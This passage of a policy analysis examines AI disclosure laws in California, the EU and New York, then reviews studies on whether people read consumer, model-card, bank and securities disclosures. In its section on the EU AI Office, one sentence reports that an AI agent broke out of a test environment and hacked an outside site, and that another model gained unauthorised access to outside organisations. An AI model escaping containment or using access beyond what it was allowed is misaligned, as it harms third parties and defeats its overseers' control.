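- other steps taken under the developer's published safety framework.

A developer that includes all this information in a model card or system card "shall be deemed in compliance". Documents that began as a voluntary practice can therefore satisfy a legal duty without changing format.

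In the Act's findings, the legislature complained that not all developers were reporting consistently and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It did not provide a template, however, or define a summary. A large developer might try these invented sentences:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risks under our framework. It did not reach any of our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part. We took the other steps that the framework requires.

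They cover all four subjects, but a reader could not tell which tests the developer ran or how close the model came to a threshold. The leading developers' system cards already disclose far more than this minimum.

For such firms, the law's main effect is probably to make their statements riskier. A large developer can be fined for a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This should discourage lies, but it also makes precise claims riskier than vague ones. An attorney general can check "the model failed all 40 tasks" against the company's records, but would find "the model showed limited capability" much harder to check.

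SB 53 also penalises large developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks. This may encourage vague promises, since a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise of 20 days of outside testing. The law limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover ten subjects. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so critics can see if a specific promise has become vague. They would be less likely to notice a framework that was vague from the start.

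SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents. The developer must keep the full text for five years and, where it can do so safely, describe what it removed and why. Readers can see a redaction and object to it. But a developer can avoid drawing attention to a gap by writing a general sentence instead, which SB 53 does not require it to explain.

The penalties are modest. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Smaller developers must publish the basic report, but the penalty section does not apply to them. Only the attorney general can sue, and California did not appear to have brought any public case under the Act by early December 2026.

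Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public relies on officials to notice boilerplate in them.

### California's "high-level summary"

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that is available to the public in California. Developers must post "a high-level summary of the datasets used" on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must address. Half of them begin with the word "whether", as in whether the datasets include personal information, so a yes or no might be enough. Another allows the number of data points to be "in general ranges". The following invented summary touches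 on all twelve topics in 58 words:

> Our datasets come from public websites, licensors and users, and we use them to train the system to answer questions. They contain trillions of words and images. Some are copyrighted, some are licensed, and some include personal and aggregate consumer information. We filtered them for quality. We began collecting them in 2019, continue to do so, and first used them in 2020. We also use synthetic data.

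With different dates, this description would fit most chatbots on the market, and nobody knows whether it would comply with the law. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in January that the law does not specify how much detail is required, and that the attorney general had not issued guidance or enforced it. He thought the summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic were general, especially OpenAI's.

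The law has no penalty of its own either. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and it is unclear whether one vague summary would count as one violation or many. The state's Justice Department has at least asked for money to monitor and enforce the duty, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

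The best evidence on what "high-level" means comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, which sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to have the law struck down. It argued that the law forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. The next day it posted a limited summary which, it said, revealed no trade secrets. To sue, xAI had to show that it was at risk of enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the state would not rule out taking action, and that Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that xAI faced a credible threat because it had published so little and wanted to publish no more.

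That exchange is the closest thing yet to an official sign that a thin summary might not be enough. It is a weak sign, because the state only declined to promise not to act against xAI and did not identify anything wrong with the summary.

On 4 March 2026, Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone" but that the list of topics after it was precise enough. His reading makes it easier for the state to act against a summary that omits a topic, but gives it little help against one that mentions every topic with almost no detail.

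Bernal also rejected xAI's suggestion that no consumer could learn anything useful from such summaries. Before relying on a model for medical questions, for example, a consumer might want to know whether it had trained on certain medical data. But he added that further litigation might "demonstrate the limited utility of high-level dataset summaries" for important consumer decisions, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim.

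To defeat the trade-secret argument, California's lawyers emphasise how little the law requires and say that xAI has not identified one secret it would have to publish. Sokhansanj similarly argued that the attorney general could substantially weaken xAI's claim by accepting the general summaries that xAI's competitors have posted. But to defeat the First Amendment argument, the state has to show that the summaries are useful to consumers, which gets harder as they get vaguer. If California wins by arguing that the law requires very little, developers will be able to cite that argument when the state later complains about boilerplate.

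xAI's appeal is still undecided. In its written arguments, it claimed that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals decide what data to collect. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief on the other side, which argued that courts should be relatively lenient towards laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. The federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, according to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision, and the duty remained in force. The stakes go beyond training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could also defeat other transparency laws.

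### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year talking to developers. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of them, describes the office's approach as very cooperative. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues are "not sufficient".

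The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered two matters.

The European Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The requests therefore mainly targeted missing documents and replies. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers gave only cursory information about their data or none, but Virkkunen did not say that a cursory form was enough to prompt a request. Some of the companies may have published a vague form and then ignored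 a question about it, in which case the Commission was indirectly pursuing vague disclosure.

Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security, access for outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models. The questions followed a summer in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. But the AI Office was asking about security after two serious incidents, so this is weak evidence that it will be as demanding about an ordinary field on training data.

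*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in response. These questions require numbers, places and particular decisions, so they are much harder to answer with boilerplate than a field headed "risk management".

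*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer can also be fined for ignoring a formal request or for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply. If the developer ignores the first request, the Commission can send another before it imposes a fine. A developer might therefore publish a generic summary at little risk and give specifics only when the Commission writes to it. The Commission would then be better informed, but copyright holders and researchers would still have only the generic summary.

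No fine for a poor summary was publicly known by early December 2026, but four months is too short to conclude much from this. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others but fined none in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The AI Office has fewer people to do this work, and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030.

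Christoph also warned that gaps could "harden into accepted practice" unless the AI Office found them early. This resembles Edelman's account of how employers' own measures became the standard for obeying civil rights law. The website field is probably the best place to watch for it. AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the sites it crawled, even though the field's instruction is unusually clear. If the AI Office accepts those answers, it will have difficulty enforcing any of the fields with looser instructions.

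Several policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell signed an open letter about the Act. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and test results.

### An older duty in New York

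New York City has enforced an AI disclosure law, Local Law 144, since July 2023, longer than either California or the EU. It applies to employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test the software each year for differences between groups, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. The required documents describe a tool in use, not a general-purpose AI model.

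The summary is mostly numbers. For software that picks candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group selected and divides it by the highest group's share. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. An employer can't replace these numbers with boilerplate, but it can decide that the law doesn't apply. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city defined this narrowly. An employer whose recruiters have the final say may conclude that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

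For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used automated hiring software and others may have used it in a way they believed was exempt. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing is following the law or violating it.

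The city had trouble telling them apart too. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

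New York's experience complicates the first prediction, which assumes that a regulator can tell when a required disclosure is missing. Employers there had little reason to write boilerplate because they could publish nothing at almost no risk. Strict, numerical fields may encourage employers to publish nothing, since the only way to avoid reporting an embarrassing number is to claim an exemption.

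The AI laws also leave companies some discretion over when requirements apply. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but a large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is big enough. In the EU, a company can conclude that its model isn't general-purpose. The AI Office can question such decisions more easily than New York's inspectors can, because it can demand information without waiting for a complaint. Lawmakers could make these decisions easier to check by requiring any firm that considers itself exempt to publish a sentence explaining why.

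## Experiments and field studies on whether readers use disclosures

The fourth prediction is that a firm will give specific answers if a capable reader can reward or punish it for how well it answers. Readers can do this only if they open the document. Since the 2000s, researchers have tested whether people open consumer documents, understand them and act on them, and the results are less bleak than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique suggests. Two studies of Hugging Face also give some idea of how people respond to model cards.

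### Licences and privacy notices

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, measured how often shoppers open a software licence, the contract that sets out what a buyer may do with a program. They used a research company's records of every web page visited by American households that had agreed to be tracked. From the January 2007 records, they selected visits to 66 companies that posted their licences online but did not make buyers click "I agree".

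Bakos and colleagues first defined a shopper as anyone who viewed at least two pages of a company's site, which gave 120,545 visits to software retailers. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of those visits, or about one in 2,200. Half of these shoppers left the licence page within 29 seconds, although the average licence was 2,277 words long and would have taken about eight minutes to read. Stricter definitions of a shopper raised the rate of opening the licence to 0.17% at most. In the larger version of the study, published in 2014 and covering 90 companies, one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence.

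Other researchers have found more readers. A Behavioural Insights Team report for the British government cites readership estimates from under 1% to roughly 20% for online terms and privacy policies. The browsing records are still strong evidence because they show what people did while shopping, rather than what they remember or admit. But a software licence is a contract written by the seller's lawyers, and no law required these companies to publish it as a guide for shoppers. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so some of those who ignored the big companies' licences may have been relying on reputation.

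In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used similar browsing records and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms heavily favoured the seller.

Simpler wording might help more. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested this in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* with an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which was supposedly part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*). Respondents saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. One version followed all the usual advice, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, and another followed none of it. A control group saw a blank screen.

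The policy should have alarmed anyone who understood it, because it let the researchers sell people's answers and pass them to insurance companies. Yet the simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the policy, how much they revealed, or what rights they thought they had. People were generally satisfied with the policy, including those who saw the blank screen.

Because Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such notices are useless, he and Chilton circulated a draft of their paper before collecting any data, to avoid suspicion that they had fitted the design to the results. The setting is a more serious limit, because respondents had already started a survey that looked like medical research and had no rival survey with a better policy to choose instead. The result applies best to notices that people must get past to do something they have already decided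 to do.

Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler ran an experiment that bears more directly on boilerplate. They showed 1,441 American users of email and social media extracts from Google's and Facebook's real privacy policies. Some read older, vague extracts about email scanning or facial recognition, while others read newer ones that described the same practices explicitly. They apparently read the extracts closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference to their views. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, even when they had read only the vague version.

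These participants read the wording and still treated generic and specific language alike, so inattention isn't the only obstacle. A firm writing for them would gain nothing by being specific. But lawyers and a judge had concluded that the same vague language about emails did not authorise what Google was doing.

### A better mortgage form

Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, had more success with a redesigned form in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*. American lenders had to give borrowers a statement of the cost of credit and an estimate of the fees for completing the loan. Lacko and Pappalardo designed a three-page replacement with all the main costs on the first page. They then asked 819 recent mortgage borrowers in 12 places to answer questions about two hypothetical loans, half using the existing forms and half using the new one.

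People using the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 80% for people using the new form. Borrowers with good credit did only slightly better on the existing forms than those with poor credit (62.0% against 59.6%), so the forms confused both groups.

The biggest gain was in identifying the total charges due up front. Nearly nine in ten people could not find this figure on the existing forms, and the new form raised the share who got it right by 66 percentage points. Lenders had not been required to state that total, so much of the improvement probably came from adding it rather than from a clearer layout.

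The new form also replaced boilerplate about the penalty that some loans charge if the borrower repays early. The existing statement warned only that the borrower "may" have to pay one, and two-thirds of the people who read it did not realise that the loan they were shown carried a penalty. The new form stated whether the loan had one and how large it was, and the share of correct answers rose by 24 points. Unlike in the privacy experiment, a specific answer clearly helped ordinary readers. They were looking for a fact about one loan, whereas the privacy participants were judging what they had agreed to and seem to have relied largely on their existing beliefs.

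People still made mistakes with the new form. It highlighted the single large payment due at the end of some loans, but 30% of people missed this payment on either form. About a quarter of those using the new form could not tell which of two loans was cheaper. Lacko and Pappalardo also tested comprehension under favourable conditions, since they gave people the form and asked them to search it. They did not test whether borrowers would study the form at a lender's office, or take a cheaper loan because of it.

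### Payday loans

Bertrand and Morse (2010), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, measured borrowers' real choices. A payday loan falls due on the borrower's next payday and typically costs $15 to $17 per $100, usually equivalent to an annual interest rate above 400%. The law already required lenders to disclose that rate, and borrowers signed forms that included it. Yet when researchers later telephoned 185 of the study's borrowers, about half said they did not know the annual rate on a typical payday loan. Many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, such as 17%.

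A national chain of lenders agreed to let Bertrand and Morse print extra information on the envelopes in which it handed over the cash. No law required these envelopes. The 77 participating stores used different envelopes on different days, in an order that the researchers had randomised:

- one compared the annual rate on a payday loan with the rates on credit cards, car loans and mortgages;
- one added up the fees for borrowing $300, from $45 for two weeks to $270 for three months, and gave the equivalent cost on a credit card, from $2.50 to $15;
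- one showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before they pay it off;
- the control group got the chain's ordinary envelope.

Over roughly the next four months, people in the control group borrowed in 54% of their pay periods. The envelope that added up the fees reduced that share by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also reduced the average amount borrowed per pay period by $55, compared with $38 for the envelope on annual rates and $28 for the one on renewals. These estimates are too imprecise to rank the envelopes with confidence. A savings planner with tips on cutting expenses, given to a randomly chosen half of the participants, had no effect.

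The study has important limits. Only about a fifth of the borrowers invited to take part agreed (1,441, coincidentally the same number as in the email and social media experiment). The loan records came from one chain, so some people may have borrowed from a competitor instead. People who saw the most effective envelope still borrowed in about 48% of their pay periods. Bertrand and Morse took no position on whether better disclosure would be enough to fix payday lending, but noted that an 11% reduction is large for such a cheap measure.

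The timing was also unusual, because the envelope reached borrowers too late to affect their current loan and was aimed at the next one. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) explains that people who walk into a payday lender have already decided to borrow and are unlikely to change their minds at the counter. The envelope also had the repayment date written on it, which gave them a reason to keep it.

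### The dispute over restaurant grades

Supporters of disclosure have relied heavily on the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County must display. Fung and colleagues' favourable account, for example, included the finding that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses, but that finding has not held up well.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, examines restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens, and by mid-January the county was issuing letter grades in a standard format. Restaurants had little time to prepare, which made the change a good natural experiment. Jin and Leslie matched inspection records with tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards,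 restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

Scores could have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more generous. Jin and Leslie used hospital records to find out which. They took the change in admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles and subtracted the change in the rest of California. They compared the result with the same calculation for other digestive illnesses, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. Food-related admissions had fallen by about 20%.

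Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with hospital data going back to 1983. The original data began in 1995, just after a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California had peaked. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the county introduced grades in 1998, and they also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading rules. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, as if they had also introduced grades that year, they found nearly the same "effect".

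They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Once they dropped that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result. They still found a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California, and they suggested that the grades might have had effects beyond the county. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reported that adding two earlier years of data left no evidence of any effect on hospital admissions. The critics' case is stronger, mainly because a method that shows benefits from grading in places without new grades can't be trusted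 in Los Angeles either.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so it still seems likely that diners paid attention to the grades. But the hospital records were the main reason to think that the higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without them, the scores may instead have risen because inspectors were generous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have introduced restaurant grades since the original study, and Ho and colleagues found that people cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates over adopting them.

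### What readers respond to

The table sets out how the studies differed in what readers received.

| Study | Could readers compare it with something? | When did they get it? | Who chose the wording? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakos and colleagues, software licences | Only by reading several contracts | Before buying, if they clicked | The seller | Almost nobody opened it |
| Ben-Shahar and Chilton, privacy notices | No | During a survey | The researchers | Little or no effect |
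| Lacko and Pappalardo, mortgage form | Yes, the same costs for two loans | During a test | The researchers | More correct answers, no real choices tested |
| Bertrand and Morse, payday envelopes | Yes, for example with a credit card | After one loan and before the next | The researchers | 11% less frequent borrowing with the best envelope |
| Jin and Leslie, restaurant grades | Yes, one letter for each restaurant | At the door | The county | Revenue followed the grades, health benefit doubtful |

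People responded when the disclosure gave a figure or grade they could easily compare, came before their decision, and could not be reworded by the seller. Five studies are too few to show which of these features matters most, but the failure of the privacy notices shows that preventing sellers from rewording a disclosure is not enough by itself.

Payday lenders had to state the annual rate as a single number in a legally required format, on a form that borrowers signed before they got the money, yet about half of those surveyed still didn't know it. The envelopes either printed that rate beside the rates on more familiar loans or gave the cost in dollars instead. Readers seem to find a figure much more useful when somebody has already made the comparison for them.

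Most fields in an AI document fall far short of this. The EU's size bands for training data allow only crude comparisons. Test scores are more promising, but a developer can usually choose which tests to report in its own system card. A prose description of training data has none of the useful features unless someone else reads it and turns it into a grade.

### Do model cards affect downloads?

Model cards on Hugging Face are voluntary, and many popular models once had almost no documentation. In November 2022, Liang, Rajani and colleagues ran an experiment on 42 of these models, reported in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Each model was among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The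 team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

Researchers added model cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, no more than the 2.4% rise in the control group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while those of the control group did not change significantly.

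Liang and colleagues suggested that the Thanksgiving holiday might have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday should have reduced downloads in the control group as well. The researchers also acknowledged that the sample was small and called for larger randomised trials. Detailed cards may increase downloads, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

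Even a clear increase in downloads would not prove that anyone had understood the cards. A program can download a model automatically, and a person may copy the sample code and download the model without reading the section on limitations. Every new card in the experiment was detailed, so the experiment cannot show whether 600 words of boilerplate would have had the same effect. Downloads may even be the wrong measure of success, since a card that warned hospitals not to use a model should lead some of them to choose another one, which would reduce downloads.

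*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger and more recent study, has a similar problem. It examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face, using data collected in February 2026, and compared the most popular tenth with the least popular 80%, first by monthly downloads and then by number of likes. The popular models had longer cards (a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads), more sample code, and more links to papers and software. Card length was the best single predictor of popularity in the study's statistical model.

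The differences were still fairly small. If you picked one popular and one less popular model at random, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not claim that longer cards make models popular. A well-funded company may produce both better models and longer cards, and a developer whose model is already popular has more reason to document it.

Wu and colleagues barely discuss the results that bear most on boilerplate. They also recorded whether developers had named datasets or reported test results in the labelled data fields attached to each model, and found only negligible differences between popular and less popular models. Some developers may have given the same facts in the text of the card, so this does not prove that users ignore them. But popularity was most clearly associated with features that help someone run a model or trace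 its source, and the researchers did not measure whether the prose was specific. They looked through 18 popular cards by hand and found that 12 had something on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse, but a keyword search was enough to count these cards, so a generic warning would have been included.

### Are expert readers different?

Defenders of AI documentation can reply that most of this evidence concerns the wrong readers. A household buying antivirus software lacks the time and training to study a contract. Engineers choosing a model, companies building products on it, and researchers comparing training-data summaries are much more likely to notice a vague answer, and their scrutiny might benefit everyone else.

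In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that sellers in a competitive market will offer everyone good terms if enough buyers read the contract and sellers cannot tell those buyers from the rest. In one of their examples, a third of the buyers had to be well informed. Bakos and colleagues studied software licences to see whether this "informed minority" existed.

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of readers matters. Suppose that a software company has 1,000 customers, makes $40 from each, and could offer better terms for $2 per customer, or $2,000 in total. If two customers read the existing terms and walk away, it loses only $80. Better terms would be worth offering only if more than 50 customers, or 5%, would otherwise leave. Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation for technical support, using estimates from the software market. They concluded that sellers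 would do better to lose every customer who reads the terms than to offer support, and that this would probably still be true if readers were ten times as common.

AI developers may be in a different position. One business customer can be worth as much as thousands of households, so a few careful readers could matter a great deal. A developer also needs to write a specific answer only once for all its customers, although that answer may create a large legal risk.

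The second condition is harder to meet. A software company that posts one licence has to offer the same terms to readers and non-readers, but an AI developer usually knows who its large customers are and can answer their questions in private. EU law also entitles companies that build on a model to information that the public does not see. Expert customers could therefore get excellent private documents while the public ones stay as generic as before. The public would benefit indirectly if those customers rejected unsafe models, but would be no better informed.

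Researchers and journalists who work from public documents are more useful to everyone else. AI Accountability Lab reduces a long training-data summary to a letter grade, such as an A+ or an F, roughly as a county inspector does for a restaurant kitchen. A Los Angeles restaurant has to post its grade in the window, but no law requires a developer to show customers an F. The grade can affect the developer only if a buyer or regulator acts on it or a newspaper reports it.

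In the privacy experiment, a judge objected to wording that ordinary users accepted, which offers some support for the idea that experts read differently. The judge also had the power to act on the objection, and a regulator such as the AI Office has similar power.

This evidence gives the fourth prediction only partial support. Software companies had almost no readers to worry about, and restaurants whose customers responded to grades did get higher scores. But the restaurants did not write their own grades, and none of these studies measured whether firms write more specifically for readers who have power over them. The popular models on Hugging Face also suggest that the prediction is too broad. People who download models often have considerable technical skill, and they seem to reward documentation that helps them get a model running. A developer who wants their approval therefore has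 much more reason to be precise about the code than about where the training data came from.

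## Measuring boilerplate in bank privacy notices and company reports

Researchers have used software to analyze thousands of bank privacy notices and company reports to find out what firms write when the law requires them to disclose something. American law requires both documents, but a bank can answer mostly with yes or no, while a listed company describes its risks in its own words.

### A form with fixed answers

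The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required American banks to send privacy notices, and at first each institution wrote its own. Sheng and Cranor (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*, found that the notices became more complete but that the choices they offered customers did not change significantly. Large banks and credit card companies did the minimum and used the law's exceptions to share information without giving customers a choice.

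In 2009 eight federal agencies published an optional two-page model form for the privacy notices that banks must provide. A bank that uses the form properly has met its disclosure duty, under a "safe harbor" set out in the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). The agencies also phased out their own sample clauses, which banks had been able to copy into their notices (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Federal Agencies Release Model Privacy Notice*, 2009).

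The form's table of yes-or-no answers covers up to seven reasons for sharing information, and also states whether customers can limit each kind.

Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur (2016) used a program to read such tables. It searched Google for the forms of 19,329 banks, credit unions and other institutions on official lists, and copied the answers into a database. Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies*, which quotes their paper, reports that the program found 6,191 completed forms. Some of the other institutions may have used the form but posted it where the program could not find it or sent it only by mail.

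The database made it possible to compare banks on a large scale for the first time. Cranor and colleagues turned it into a website where people could look up the banks in their area. Larger banks generally did worse on privacy.

It also exposed mistakes. The law requires institutions to let customers refuse sharing for three of the seven reasons. About 100 institutions, or 2%, stated that they shared information for one of these three reasons and that customers could not limit it. Anyone could see the problem from the form alone by reading the two boxes together. In an earlier, smaller check, the researchers had contacted 24 institutions with unlawful answers, and some replied that the form was wrong and did not match their practice. These institutions had given specific but false answers, probably through carelessness, as the fifth prediction leads us to expect where nobody checks.

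### What the larger banks answered

*Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the same form about ten years later. The researchers visited the websites of 2,073 of the largest American commercial banks between October 2024 and January 2025. They used a language model to transcribe the forms, because ordinary software misreads the sideways table cells, and checked and corrected all the results by hand. They analysed 2,002 completed forms, concentrating on the four reasons that involve marketing.

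| Reason for sharing | Banks that said yes, of those with that row | Must customers be able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own marketing | 1,542 of 2,002 (77%) | No |
| Joint marketing with other financial companies | 879 of 2,002 (44%) | No |
| Marketing by companies under the same ownership | 329 of 1,070 (31%) | Yes |
| Marketing by unrelated companies | 65 of 1,925 (3%) | Yes |

These answers distinguish one bank from another. Nearly all the banks also gave customers a way to refuse where the law required it, so Xian and colleagues found fewer violations than Cranor's team had. Banks may have improved, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the later study left out credit unions and the smallest banks.

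A bank still has some discretion, because it decides which row an arrangement belongs in. If it classifies a deal with an insurer as joint marketing, it does not have to let customers opt out. Xian and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not show that banks do it. Only 6% of the banks that did joint marketing chose to let customers opt out of it.

The more serious weakness is that a "no" on the form covers less than most customers would think. The form concerns information connected with financial products, so a bank can truthfully answer that it does not share information with unrelated companies for their marketing and still let advertisers track visitors to its website. Of the 915 banks that had both the form and at least one other privacy policy, 505 answered "no" to some kind of sharing on the form and described related sharing elsewhere. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the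 form's narrow scope and do not accuse the banks of breaking the law.

That figure of 505 mixes trivial and serious cases. Of the 494 banks that denied sharing with unrelated companies for marketing but disclosed something related in another policy, 333 disclosed cookies that measure how people use their websites. Only 140 said they shared personal information for marketing, and 17 said they sold it.

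An earlier report by the US Government Accountability Office, *Consumer Privacy* (2020), reviewed 60 completed forms, concluded that they gave a limited view of what banks collect and share, and recommended updating the form. The agency responsible for the form had not considered updating it because it had heard no complaints from industry or consumer groups. Regulators also did not routinely check compliance with the privacy rules between 2014 and 2018, since they considered the risk low. A template with fixed answers prevents vague wording, but someone still has to keep its questions up to date.

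### Where the boilerplate went

The table has no room for boilerplate, but banks can write freely in a box for "other important information" on the form's second page. Xian and colleagues found text in this box on 718 forms. Of these, 332 mentioned California, whose own law places further restrictions on financial companies. On most of the 332, the bank told Californians something definite, typically that it would not share their information with unrelated companies for marketing without permission. On twenty, the bank said only that, in accordance with California law, it did not share information "except as permitted by law".

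That sentence would be true of any bank that obeys the law. A total of 115 banks used the phrase or a close equivalent when they denied sharing information, and 96 of them had answered "yes" to at least one kind of marketing on the form. Banks may have taken the wording from the regulators' old sample clauses. If so, the agencies had helped to spread wording that they then spent years trying to get rid of.

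This is fairly good evidence for the second prediction, that a firm will be specific in some fields and generic in others. The same bank, under the same law, gave a definite answer in the table and an empty one in a sentence on much the same subject. But the difference comes from the design of the field as well as the risk of answering it. On joint marketing, 879 banks gave the unflattering answer "yes" because the form offered only yes or no.

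Fixed fields also require banks to address every listed practice. In their other policies, most banks did not mention practices they presumably did not engage in, so readers could not be sure. Software found marketing cookies from other companies on 1,252 of the banks' websites, but only 184 of those banks mentioned such cookies in any policy. A row for cookies would have required the rest to answer yes or no.

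### Three ways to score free text

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has required American listed companies to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports, called 10-Ks, since 2005. A company does not have to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost, so the safest course is to describe in general terms everything that might go wrong. In 2010 the SEC told companies to "avoid generic risk factor disclosure that could apply to any company".

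Researchers have since developed several ways of measuring whether companies comply. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, looked for phrases that many companies share. Software lists every run of four consecutive words in a set of reports and marks the ones that appear in more than a chosen share of them. It then counts every word in any sentence that contains a marked phrase:

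> boilerplate = words in sentences with a shared phrase ÷ total words

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, counted particulars instead. Their software picks out the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money:

> specificity = number of named items ÷ total words

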